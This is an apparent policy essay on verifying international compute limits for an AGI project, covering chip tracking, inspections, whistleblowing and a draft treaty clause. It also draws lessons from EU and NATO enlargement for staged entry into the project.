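Any fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train now would take an eighth of that in three years. That would be well under the limit, and 100,000 chips could train the model in 36 days.

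Developers can also spread one training run across several data centres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The total computation still counts towards the limit, but inspectors have to add it up across sites, and perhaps across companies and countries.

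Computation after the initial training is another gap. A developer can train an existing model further, use a large model to teach a smaller one, or give a finished model longer to work on each answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. Limiting the time a model spends on answers would be harder, because it would restrict ordinary use, which is what most members want from AI. Declarations of chips help because they show how much computing power a state has for any purpose.

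### From chip counts to staff reports

Inspectors would probably begin with chips because they can count them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI needs computing hardware and that large amounts of it are detectable. Few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Governments can already use sales and customs records to trace chips. No register yet follows each chip from the factory to its data centre, but Ansari thinks building one needs engineering work and no fundamental research. Signals sent to a chip from several servers could also help establish its location, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. MIRI warns that a well-resourced state could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location.

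Site inspections could start almost immediately. Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. A state that doesn't want visitors could offer a live video tour in which the auditor directs the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such tours as relatively established but relatively invasive, and suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for wider AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows another practice from nuclear inspectors, who examine a building's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors can establish what is in the building on the day they visit, but not what the chips computed before then.

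Inspectors would depend on satellites, electricity records and tips to find undeclared sites. Large data centres can be recognised by their rows of cooling towers, which are unusual beside a fairly small building. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Those results assume that nobody is hiding anything. If operators deliberately conceal sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A site at the top of that range could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a year.

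Power monitoring gives some idea of what a declared site is doing. Data centres already meter their electricity, and large training runs draw a lot of it steadily. Climate simulations do too, so power readings alone could cause false alarms, and Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen. Finer measurements look promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports a laboratory test on one chip that detected at least 99.9% of the intervals containing hidden training, but the method could fail without warning if the operator had corrupted the baseline recording. Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but the method is not meant to detect undeclared chips.

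Inspectors would need testable logs to check what the chips are running. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work without exposing secrets. The data centre gives inspectors a short code for each piece of work. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. Inspectors later choose some pieces at random, and the state sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, check the work against the rules, and release only the result.

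The inspectors would not have to repeat everything. If 1% of the entries are false and a repeat always exposes a false one, then 300 random checks would find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The neutral data centre is still a proposal, however, and random checks can't find work on chips that nobody declared.

Hardware could automate some of these checks. Leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which keep data hidden from the machine's owner and can confirm which program ran. Ansari says these features still need research before governments could rely on them to verify a treaty. Tamper-proof meters that count a chip's operations are further off. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to adopt the new chips. A project that waited for the meters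 might reach AGI before they were in place.

Devices attached outside the chip could be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think some might take only months to design and install. But Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might require millions of sensors, and that states could probably get around such devices until there has been much more research and testing. Both could be right, since a device that works is easier to build than one that resists tampering by a determined government with permanent access to the building.

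The precision of these devices matters more as a state gets more chips. If a state has a million chips and inspectors can account for its computing only to within 10%, they could miss the work of 100,000 chips, which is enough to pass 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days.

Protected reporting by staff needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and scheduling regular meetings with inspectors so that an employer can't easily keep a worried engineer from talking to them. The inspectors could also offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Violations are harder to hide when many people work on a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With ten carefully chosen people, it would be only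 10%. Loyalty, fear and AI that does more of the engineering could lower that chance further.

A rational cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 99% chance of catching illegal training on declared chips but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Better meters might therefore add little unless inspectors also get better at finding undeclared sites, which may be the harder problem.

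### Secrets and ageing limits

Governments will object to inspections because they can expose secrets. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and logs could reveal military or commercial work. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. These measures would probably satisfy a state that only uses AI and has little to hide, but they would not satisfy a rival whose intelligence agencies run AI on the same kind of chips.

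One compromise is to let each state keep a small number of declared chips closed to inspectors. With an allowance of 20,000 H100s, a state would need about four years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. This would be tolerable at first, but the allowance would have to shrink as algorithms improved, and states would have to promise not to combine their closed chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese authors, argues that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on shared risks. Smaller members might also benefit from verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States.

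A second objection is that a threshold soon becomes outdated. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the limit. At the same time, ordinary commercial models grow past it. The UN estimates that training computation doubles roughly every six months, and at that rate the largest runs would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 months. A limit that only a few developers could reach when the founders wrote it might soon affect many more, including some whose models pose little danger.

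Regular reviews would help, but the members would have to agree on a reason for changing the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* explains that conditions that track the risk accurately are harder to verify. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but that doesn't show whether the risk has fallen. A condition such as "safety research has advanced enough" is closer to what matters, but states would argue for years about whether it had been met. The paper recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

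Who can change the compute limit also matters. Forethought's draft leaves changes to the project and does not list them among the major decisions. If they count as ordinary decisions, the United States could make them alone. It could then lower the limit below the size of a training run that an outsider had already started while following the rules.

### A clause that also binds the core

The most serious objection is that the core exempts itself from the compute limit. Under Forethought's plan, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, while everyone else would need its permission to exceed the limit. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, since it allows five states to keep weapons that the others renounce. An AGI project can't remove this inequality entirely, because its purpose is to build something it asks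 others not to build.

The agreement can make the core follow the same procedure as outsiders. The core can never meet the condition "Outsiders shall not train above 10²⁷ FLOP", but it can meet "Nobody shall train above 10²⁷ FLOP without notice, inspection, a security audit and safety tests". Some of the inspectors must come from outside the core, or it would be approving itself. They need to measure the training run and see the test results, but they don't need a copy of the weights.

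A clause along these lines might read as follows, with an inspectorate that employs staff from every tier:

1. No participating state, founders included, will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or let anyone do so on its territory, unless the project has approved the run and the inspectorate has confirmed that it meets paragraph 3. The count includes later training of the same model.
2. Within 60 days of applying, and every six months afterwards, each state will give the inspectorate a list of its sites with the computing power of 1,000 or more H100 chips, the chips' serial numbers and sealed logs of their work. It will admit inspectors to a listed site within three days, and to any other site within seven days if the inspectorate gives reasons. It will not punish anyone for reporting a suspected breach.
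3. At least 90 days before an approved run, the state or project responsible will declare its location, size and purpose and pass a security audit. Before releasing the model, it will give the inspectorate the full results of the agreed safety tests.
4. Within 90 days of receiving a state's evidence, the inspectorate will publish a finding of "met", "not met" or "undecided", with reasons. The state may then correct a fault or send more evidence within 60 days.
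5. A state may instead appeal within 30 days to three arbitrators. The state chooses one, the inspectorate chooses another, and those two choose the third. They will rule within 60 days. The state keeps any benefits it already has until then, unless the arbitrators find an immediate danger.
6. The members will review the limit every year. A change requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of most participating states. A lower limit takes effect after six months and does not apply to finished models.

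An applicant that used all the time allowed for its declaration and appeal would have a final answer within 240 days of applying. The appeal exists because even good inspectors will accuse some honest states. Suppose five of 100 participating states are cheating. If the inspectors catch 80% of the cheats and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will accuse four guilty states and about five innocent ones. Inspectors also need the "undecided" finding, because without it they would have to treat weak evidence as a breach or a pass.

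The six-month delay in paragraph 6 protects states from sudden changes, but it would also let a state with a million H100s complete six training runs at the old limit before the new one applied. The founders could shorten the delay for runs that have not begun, though applicants would lose some of the predictability they want.

The project could apply most of paragraph 2 now, since lists, visits and staff reports need no new technology. The sealed logs would be weak evidence until inspectors had a trusted place to test them. Until then, "undecided" might be the accurate finding for any state with hundreds of thousands of chips, including the United States.

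No clause can force a powerful founder to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that members could presume that any state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. If the United States turned inspectors away from a project data centre, the other founders would have to make the same presumption and decide whether to use their kill switches.

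## Staging entry with a reward for each step, as the EU does

Inspectors can establish whether a state meets the conditions for entry, but the state still needs a reason to meet them. The European Union has had to give such a reason to more than a dozen applicants since the 1990s. It asks them to change their courts, their markets and thousands of laws, and it rewards them in stages, with full membership as the last reward.

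### The route into the EU

A European state applies to the EU's member governments, which ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for an opinion. According to the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union*, the members then decide unanimously whether to make the state a candidate, whether to open negotiations, and later whether to open each group of subjects. A candidate gains recognition and usually money, but the Commission notes in its glossary that the status gives no automatic right to join.

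EU leaders agreed on the basic criteria in Copenhagen in June 1993. An applicant must have:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities
- a market economy that works and can cope with competition inside the EU
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union

The leaders added that the EU must be able to absorb new members. An applicant cannot control this, so it could meet all three criteria and still have to wait.

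The candidate has to adopt all of EU law, so the negotiations that come next are mainly about how and when. They cover 33 chapters, on subjects such as food safety, grouped into six clusters. The European Commission's *Steps towards joining* explains that the Commission first examines how well prepared the candidate is in each chapter, which it calls screening. If the gap is large, the members may set opening benchmarks, tasks the candidate must finish before talks on the chapter can start. For most chapters they also set closing benchmarks, which define what it must do to close the chapter. Courts, fundamental rights and public administration come first, and according to the European Commission (2022), no chapter can close until the candidate meets interim benchmarks on the rule of law. Closure is provisional, and the EU can reopen a chapter if the candidate fails to keep up its reforms.

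Finally, the members and the candidate sign an accession treaty. The European Parliament must consent, and every signatory must ratify the treaty under its own constitution. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) points out that one failed ratification is enough to block entry.

This gives each member many chances to stop an applicant. There is one unanimous decision on candidate status, one on opening talks, six on clusters, 33 on closing chapters and one on the treaty, or 42 in total. With 27 members, that makes 1,134 opportunities for a veto, before ratification. If each member objected at random only once in a thousand times, the chance that nobody ever objected would be

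0.999¹¹³⁴ ≈ 32%

In practice, most vetoes come from a few members with a grievance, often neighbours of the applicant, and the applicant may be unable to settle the grievance through any reform.

### Why governments comply

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, explained candidates' behaviour with the external incentives model, in which a government adopts the EU's rules if the reward, weighted by its credibility, is larger than what the government would lose at home by complying. Complying takes money, but a government may care more about losing votes or its hold on power. Clear conditions and early rewards should also make adoption more likely.

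Credibility has two sides, because the EU must be believable both when it promises the reward and when it threatens to withhold it. Let p be the chance that a state gets the reward if it complies, and q the chance that it gets the reward anyway. With a reward R and a cost C, the state complies if

(p − q) × R > C

Suppose R is 10 and C is 4. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the left side is 8, so the state complies. If a hostile member will probably veto the state's entry whatever the state does, p might be 0.3 and q zero. The left side is then 3, so the state doesn't comply. The state also refuses if the members want it so badly that they would probably admit it unreformed. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.7, the left side is only 2.5. An AGI project could easily make this mistake with a country that supplies essential chipmaking machines.

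The 2004 study drew on case studies of many policy areas in Central and Eastern Europe. It compared the external incentives model with two others, in which governments adopt rules because they come to see them as right or because the rules solve a problem at home. The external incentives model explained the results best, but governments responded differently to different types of condition. Whether they made the democratic reforms the EU demanded depended on how much the government in office stood to lose. They adopted most of the ordinary EU legislation required of them once membership became a credible prospect.

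In 1997, for example, the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of negotiations because of the undemocratic conduct of its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar. Mečiar still did not reform, because fair competition threatened his power. But he lost office after the 1998 election, the next government moved quickly, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with its neighbours.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, retested the model on the eastern members after they had joined and on the candidates in Southeast Europe. The model still explained most of the variation between countries and policy areas, and credibility stood out as the crucial condition.

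Türkiye and North Macedonia had much less reason than the 2004 entrants to trust the promise. Türkiye became a candidate in 1999 and then abolished the death penalty and eased limits on the Kurdish language. Talks began in 2005, but under a framework that described them as open-ended. A year later the EU froze eight chapters because Türkiye would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus, and France and Cyprus later blocked others. Some French and German leaders openly opposed Turkish membership on any terms. Reform slowed and then reversed, and European Newsroom now describes Türkiye's application as essentially frozen. The EU's wavering was probably not the only cause, because democratic reform also became riskier for a Turkish government that was concentrating power.

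North Macedonia fits the model better. It became a candidate in 2005, and the Commission first recommended opening talks in 2009, but Greece objected to the country's name, which was then Macedonia. The government changed the name in 2019, which did it great political damage. France then blocked the talks because it wanted a new accession procedure, and Bulgaria later blocked them over a dispute about history and language. In 2022 the EU asked the country to amend its constitution again to mention the Bulgarian minority. By then the promise of membership was worth little, and in 2024 voters elected a government that refused to make the change without guarantees.

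The comparison is imperfect because the 2004 entrants were also keener to join, and no member had a lasting quarrel with most of them. But North Macedonia had already shown that it would make large sacrifices to join, so it is hard to blame the delay on a lack of interest.

### Limits on newcomers' rights

States that complete the process do not always get full rights at once. The political scientist Christina Schneider studied why, most fully in *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009). Enlargement may benefit the EU overall while hurting particular members, such as those that would receive less farm money or more migrant workers. Those members can veto it. Limiting the newcomers' rights for a time shifts some of the gains to those members, so they allow the enlargement. The newcomers accept because limited membership is better than none.

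The best-known case is the limit on workers from the eight eastern countries that joined in 2004. Existing members could keep their labour markets closed to them for two years, then for three more, and for a final two if those markets faced serious disturbance. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened theirs immediately, while Germany and Austria used all seven years. Farmers in the new members also started with 25% of the direct payments that farmers in existing members received, and did not get the full rate until 2013.

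These limits were tolerable because they ended on set dates without another vote. An AGI project could most usefully copy this part of Schneider's bargain. A new member might accept a smaller share of computing time for three years if the founders could not extend the period. If they could extend it, the new member would in effect have joined a lower tier.

### Hungary and the loss of leverage

After entry, a state has the main reward whether or not it continues to comply. In the formula, p and q are nearly equal, so even a small burden is enough to make it stop complying. The EU can still take a member to court and fine it, which works fairly well for ordinary legislation, but its means of protecting democracy are much weaker.

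Hungary joined the EU in 2004. Viktor Orbán became prime minister again in 2010, and his party used a two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution, change the election rules and force many judges to retire early. The EU's court ruled against the retirement law in 2012. Hungary amended the law, but most of those judges did not get their old posts back.

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the members to suspend a government's votes for a serious breach of the EU's values, but all the other governments must first agree that the breach exists. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018. Poland's government, which was in a similar dispute, promised to protect Hungary, and the members never suspended Hungary's votes.

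Withholding money had more effect. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a newer rule that requires only a qualified majority. A year later, after Hungary had reformed parts of its judiciary, the Commission unblocked about €10 billion of other funds, the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to veto membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán left the room during the decision, and the other leaders opened the talks. A member that has lost interest in following the rules can therefore still use its veto to bargain.

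Most of the 2004 entrants are still democracies with independent courts, even though the EU lost leverage over them once they joined, and Hungary's voters removed Orbán themselves in 2026. The risk is that if a new member's government later changes course, the organisation will already have given away its best means of influencing it.

### What the EU changed in 2026

Ukraine and Moldova became candidates in June 2022 and opened talks in June 2024. They then waited two years for their first cluster of negotiating chapters to open, mostly because of Hungary. Moldova Suverană's *PAS IMPORTANT PENTRU PARCURSUL EUROPEAN AL R. MOLDOVA ȘI UCRAINEI* notes that Hungary's vetoes were about Ukraine but also delayed Moldova, because the EU was handling the two together. Once Hungary relented, progress was quick. By mid-October, 24 of 33 chapters were open for each country, according to The New Union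 Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026), and in November all 27 members agreed to open the rest. The main change between May and November was in Hungary's position rather than in the applicants.

Montenegro is furthest ahead. It closed two more chapters on 6 November, and the EU is already drafting its accession treaty. That month the Commission published roadmaps for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, with milestones for the next year, though EUbusiness' *Montenegro close to final stage of EU accession process* (2026) reports that the Commission may adjust them. Zoria's *Brussels’ new roadmap puts Moldova ahead of Russia-attacked Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine's roadmap has no joining date and depends on court and anti-corruption reforms that its parliament must pass during a war. In *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is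 here* (2026), The New Union Post expected further decisions on all four countries in December.

The Commission also wants candidates to receive more before they join. Under its framework for gradual integration, they could enter, one at a time, EU schemes in energy, transport, digital policy and defence. According to Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026), a country would have to meet the criteria for each scheme and align with the EU's overall strategic direction. Early benefits make the promise of membership more believable. But a candidate that already has most of the benefits of membership might lose interest in the last reforms, and members that dislike enlargement might decide the candidate has enough.

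The other change is a response to Hungary. In July *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026), from the Italian research institute CeSPI, reported that five of the EU's six founding countries wanted stronger safeguards. In October the Commission proposed letting other members suspend a newcomer's votes during its first 15 years if it stopped respecting the EU's values. Other governments had doubts about the 15-year length. By late November the draft treaty with Montenegro had a 10-year probation period and continued monitoring after entry, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards as non-negotiable, so Montenegro had little say in them.

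In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union* (2026), Spieker argues that the clauses violate the equality of member states. Spieker calls them a version of Article 7 for latecomers "at a discount", with a broader scope and lower thresholds. Jovana Marović makes a more practical argument in BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026). Marović accepts that members need assurance that reforms will last, but does not want Montenegro to spend years as a second-tier member.

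Probation also seems unlikely to have stopped Orbán. A 10-year period starting in 2004 would have ended in 2014, four years before the Parliament invoked Article 7. A 15-year period would have ended eight months after that vote. The EU might have acted sooner with an easier procedure, but a patient government could have waited for the period to expire.

### Stages for an AGI project

Rewards along the way matter most when applicants doubt the core. Suppose entry takes four steps, each of which costs the applicant 2. After each step there is a 20% chance that the core breaks its word and the process ends. The applicant's expected cost is

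2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) ≈ 5.9

If the core offers a single reward of 12 at the end, its expected value is 12 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.9, so the applicant never starts. If the core pays 3 after each step, the total is still 12, but the expected value is

3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 7.1

and the applicant goes ahead. Equal payments are not always best, however. If the last step is to close a national AI programme, at a cost of 5, a final payment of 3 is too small. The core should match each reward to the cost of its step.

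For the invented project with observers, associates and later members, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Reward | Check | Way back after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer in good standing | Safety findings; remote access to approved models | Inspectors confirm the list of large data centres and find no unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Correct the fault within 60 days and keep its place in the process |
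| Associate | Cheaper access; a profit share; posts for its staff in safety testing | Two years of "met" findings and a security audit | Benefits pause until inspectors confirm the repair; earlier good years still count |
| Acceding state | A seat with a fixed date; contracts; reserved computing time | Inspectors confirm that any frontier programme has closed or merged with the project | Return to associate status and try again after a year; if the core misses the date, the state may restart its programme |
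| Later member | Votes; a guarded copy of the model if it meets the security standard | The same inspections as the founders | Votes and model updates stop, then resume after a "met" finding |

The guarded copy comes last and has its own security test because it is the hardest of these rewards to withdraw. An "undecided" finding from the inspectors should delay the next reward but not cancel those the state already has. Otherwise, honest states with many chips would keep losing their status.

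The project should also avoid giving every founder a veto at every step. A state could move from observer to associate automatically, based on inspectors' findings, with a political vote required only for full membership. Each application should be handled separately, so that a quarrel with one applicant does not hold up another, as Moldova was held up.

The EU is writing special safeguards for newcomers partly because it can't tighten Article 7 for everyone without the consent of every existing member. The founders of an AGI project are better placed, because they can agree before signing a treaty that any member, themselves included, will lose votes and updates for a serious breach. Later members would then have less reason to complain of second-class treatment. The United States might refuse such a rule, but applicants would learn of the refusal before they gave anything up.

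### Where the analogy is weak

The countries that joined the EU in 2004 wanted membership. Nine of the ten held referendums in 2003, and all nine approved it. They also had few alternatives, since the Soviet trading bloc had collapsed and the EU was by far the largest market nearby. The external incentives model can therefore leave out the outside option, O in the earlier inequality. An AGI project has to account for it, because a rival such as China could decline every stage and keep building its own AGI.

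EU membership also keeps its value while an applicant waits. Montenegro applied in 2008, and the single market will still be there if it joins in 2028. An AGI project might finish its system and decide how to use it while a new associate was still completing its two years of clean inspections. The early stages would have to last months rather than years, which would leave inspectors less time to learn whether a government is reliable.

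A failed applicant would also be worse off than a failed EU candidate. If the EU turned Montenegro away, the country would keep its better courts and food inspectors. A state that closed its AI programme and was then turned away would have gained nothing useful from closing it. The table therefore puts closure late and ties it to a date. States with no programme to close risk much less, and the EU's method would probably work best for them.

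## Giving applicants a partial status, as NATO does

A country waiting to join NATO often wants protection from a particular neighbour, which can see that the protection has not started. This makes the wait more dangerous than it is for the EU, where a waiting country mostly risks wasted effort. NATO has given countries waiting to join a partial status since 1994. The observers and associates of an AGI project could face a similar problem if a powerful rival objected to their moving closer to the core.

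### What NATO gives short of its guarantee

NATO's central promise, in Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, is that members will treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Each must help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include force. Article 10 is the legal basis for NATO's open-door policy. It lets members invite new states by unanimous agreement, which is how the alliance has grown from 12 members to 32. NATO's official position, reproduced in *The Enlargement of NATO*, is that no third country has a say in these decisions.

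In January 1994 NATO created the Partnership for Peace, mainly for the former communist countries. Partners could join military exercises, plan forces for joint operations and attend some meetings at headquarters. Each partner could choose the pace and scope of its participation. The alliance also promised to consult any active partner that saw a direct threat to its territory, independence or security. This resembled the right to consultation that members have under Article 4, but partners did not receive the collective defence commitment in Article 5.

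The Membership Action Plan followed in 1999. Countries that want to join draw up yearly programmes of reform, and NATO comments on their progress. The plan's 1999 text rules out any timetable or guarantee of membership, but 11 of the 12 countries that have taken part became members. Seven joined in 2004, after five years, while North Macedonia waited 21 years, mostly because of its dispute with Greece. Bosnia and Herzegovina was the only participant left in March 2024, according to NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)*.

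| Status | What the country receives | What NATO owes it if someone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Joint exercises, help with defence planning, some meetings | Consultation |
| Action plan participant | The same, plus yearly advice on reforms | Consultation |
| Invitee | A seat at most meetings, without a vote | Consultation, until its accession takes effect |
| Member | A veto over the alliance's decisions | Help from every other member |

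A country's ties with NATO grow at every step, but its protection increases only at the last.

Some countries, such as Poland, used the partnership as a step toward NATO membership, while others remained partners long term. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are still partners and have not applied to join NATO. Finland and Sweden signed in May 1994 and stayed partners for 28 years before they applied. Russia also signed, in June 1994. It helped so many countries to agree that nobody had to decide at the outset which partners would become members.

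It also caused trouble later. When the American secretary of state described the plan to President Boris Yeltsin in October 1993, Yeltsin thought it was a substitute for enlargement and praised it warmly. Three months later NATO announced the partnership and said in the same declaration that it expected to admit democratic countries to its east.

### Criteria as signals

Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, starts from the idea that an organisation should set stricter entry conditions when it is unsure what applicants want, because states committed to cooperation will meet them and less committed states will not bother. NATO asked Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic for democratic government, civilian control of the army and settled disputes with their neighbours.

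The conditions help members judge an applicant only if they burden an untrustworthy state more than a trustworthy one. Suppose membership is worth 10 to any applicant, and the burden of meeting the conditions is 6 for a trustworthy state and 14 for an untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy state applies. If the members relax the conditions enough to halve both burdens, to 3 and 7, both states apply and the members learn nothing. They also learn nothing if applicants doubt the promise of membership, because then even the trustworthy state may stay away.

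By this standard, a subscription fee is a poor test for an AGI project, because it costs honest and dishonest states the same. Opening data centres to inspectors is a better test, because a cheating state would have to give up its secret training programme, while an honest one would only be inconvenienced. However, a state that runs legitimate military work on the same chips would also find inspection burdensome, and might look less trustworthy than it is.

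In Kydd's model, enlargement builds trust between the alliance and its new members but can destroy trust with the state left outside, which has to guess why the alliance is growing. Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* describes it as a spiral in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

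Some invented numbers show how the outsider might reason. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the alliance is aggressive. An aggressive alliance would admit a useful neighbour 90% of the time, and a peaceful one 50% of the time. If the neighbour gets in, the chance that the alliance is aggressive becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 31%

If the alliance turns the neighbour away, the figure falls to about 5%. Refusing a useful applicant that has not met the criteria can therefore reassure a rival more than any statement about peaceful intentions. An alliance that waives its criteria for a country with valuable territory or chip factories loses this way of reassuring rivals.

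Russia was not automatically alarmed by NATO enlargement. The historian Granville recounts that in August 1993 Yeltsin signed a declaration with Poland's president accepting that Poland joining NATO would not go against Russian interests. Later that year he partly retreated, insisting that enlargement take account of Russia's security concerns.

### Did the prospect of membership change applicants?

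Reiter (2001), in *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy*, found no correlation between NATO membership and the spread of democracy, either during the Cold War or after it. Portugal, a founding member, remained a dictatorship until 1974, and soldiers overthrew elected governments in Greece and Türkiye during the Cold War while both were members.

Those cases involve existing members, but criteria are meant to influence countries that want to join. Barany argues in *Europe Moves Eastward* that NATO was essential to democracy in Eastern Europe because it provided security, influenced politics broadly and shaped particular military policies. The claim about military policy is the easiest to check, and it holds up fairly well. A law that took effect in 1996, a year before NATO invited Poland to join, put the country's largely independent general staff under the defence minister. Hungary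 and Romania signed a treaty confirming their border, also in 1996.

The broader claim is much harder to establish. All ten former communist countries that joined NATO in 1999 and 2004 were also trying to join the EU, which demanded more of them and paid them for it. Most of their voters wanted democracy anyway. NATO's criteria probably changed the specific matters they covered, such as who commands the army, but crediting them with much more would be rash.

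An AGI project would also ask for specific changes, so this limited success is encouraging. But an applicant that lets in inspectors may not become any more restrained in how it uses AI against its neighbours or its own citizens.

### Bucharest, 2008

At NATO's summit in Bucharest in April 2008, the United States wanted to give Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan each. Germany and France objected, partly because Ukrainians were divided about joining, Georgia did not control two breakaway regions, and Russia was hostile to the idea. NATO's leaders compromised by declaring that both countries "will become members of NATO", without setting a date or giving either an action plan.

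The action plan made no formal promises, but RFE/RL's *NATO*, an explainer from the week of the summit, noted that every participant so far had joined or would probably do so soon. Oddly, the leaders withheld the plan and instead made a grand promise that committed nobody to do anything.

In August 2008 Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia and recognised two of its regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent. It annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. NATO met with both countries and condemned Russia, and many members later armed Ukraine, but Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence commitment, did not apply because neither country was a member.

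People still disagree about whether Bucharest contributed to these wars. The political scientist John Mearsheimer blames the promise, arguing that Russia would not tolerate NATO in Ukraine and acted to prevent it. President Vladimir Putin has long called Ukrainian membership a red line. Others blame the members for promising too little. Euronews' *Merz says it was a 'mistake' not to admit Ukraine into NATO* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called it a "mistake" not to have admitted Ukraine in 2008. But immediate admission was not under consideration at Bucharest. The United States was asking for an action plan, and it isn't obvious how that would have deterred Russia.

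A third view is that Russia wanted to control Ukraine whatever NATO did. When Russia took Crimea, Ukrainian law had barred membership of military alliances since 2010. In 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, roughly doubling the alliance's land border with Russia, Moscow complained but did not attack. Supporters of Mearsheimer's view can answer that Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does, and that the pro-Western government that took power in Kyiv in 2014 might have applied again.

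The history probably can't settle this. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) stress in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement* that any verdict on enlargement depends on what would have happened without it, and nobody knows what would have happened.

A rough calculation helps to separate the explanations. Suppose a neighbour would lose 10 if a country joined the alliance, and that attacking before it joins would cost the neighbour 6. The neighbour attacks if

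chance of entry × 10 > 6

The chance of entry might be 10% with no promise and 40% with a vague one, and the neighbour waits in both cases. A firm promise of entry in five years might raise the chance to 80%, and the neighbour attacks before the applicant can join. On these numbers, an action plan would have been more dangerous than the vague promise, unless it also increased the losses the neighbour would expect from attacking. If the neighbour wants the territory for its own sake, the chance of entry hardly matters, and only those expected losses can deter it.

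None of the three explanations supports the kind of promise NATO made to Ukraine and Georgia. The promise did harm if it provoked Russia, and it gave no protection if Russia would have attacked anyway.

Under NATO's criteria, a hostile neighbour can hold back an applicant by keeping a dispute alive, even though no third country officially has a say. The alliance's 1995 enlargement study, whose principles appear in *The Enlargement of NATO*, requires applicants to settle ethnic and territorial disputes peacefully, and makes a settlement one factor in whether to invite them. The rule is sensible, since members don't want to inherit a war.

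### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden applied on 18 May 2022 and signed accession protocols within seven weeks. They skipped the action plan, because their armed forces had trained with NATO for decades and already met most of its standards. By the end of September, 28 of the 30 members had ratified their entry.

Türkiye and Hungary delayed ratifying Finland's and Sweden's accession to NATO. Türkiye wanted Sweden in particular to act against Kurdish groups and lift limits on arms exports. Hungarian politicians complained that the applicants had criticised the state of Hungary's democracy. Finland joined in April 2023, less than 11 months after applying, and Sweden in March 2024, after nearly 22 months.

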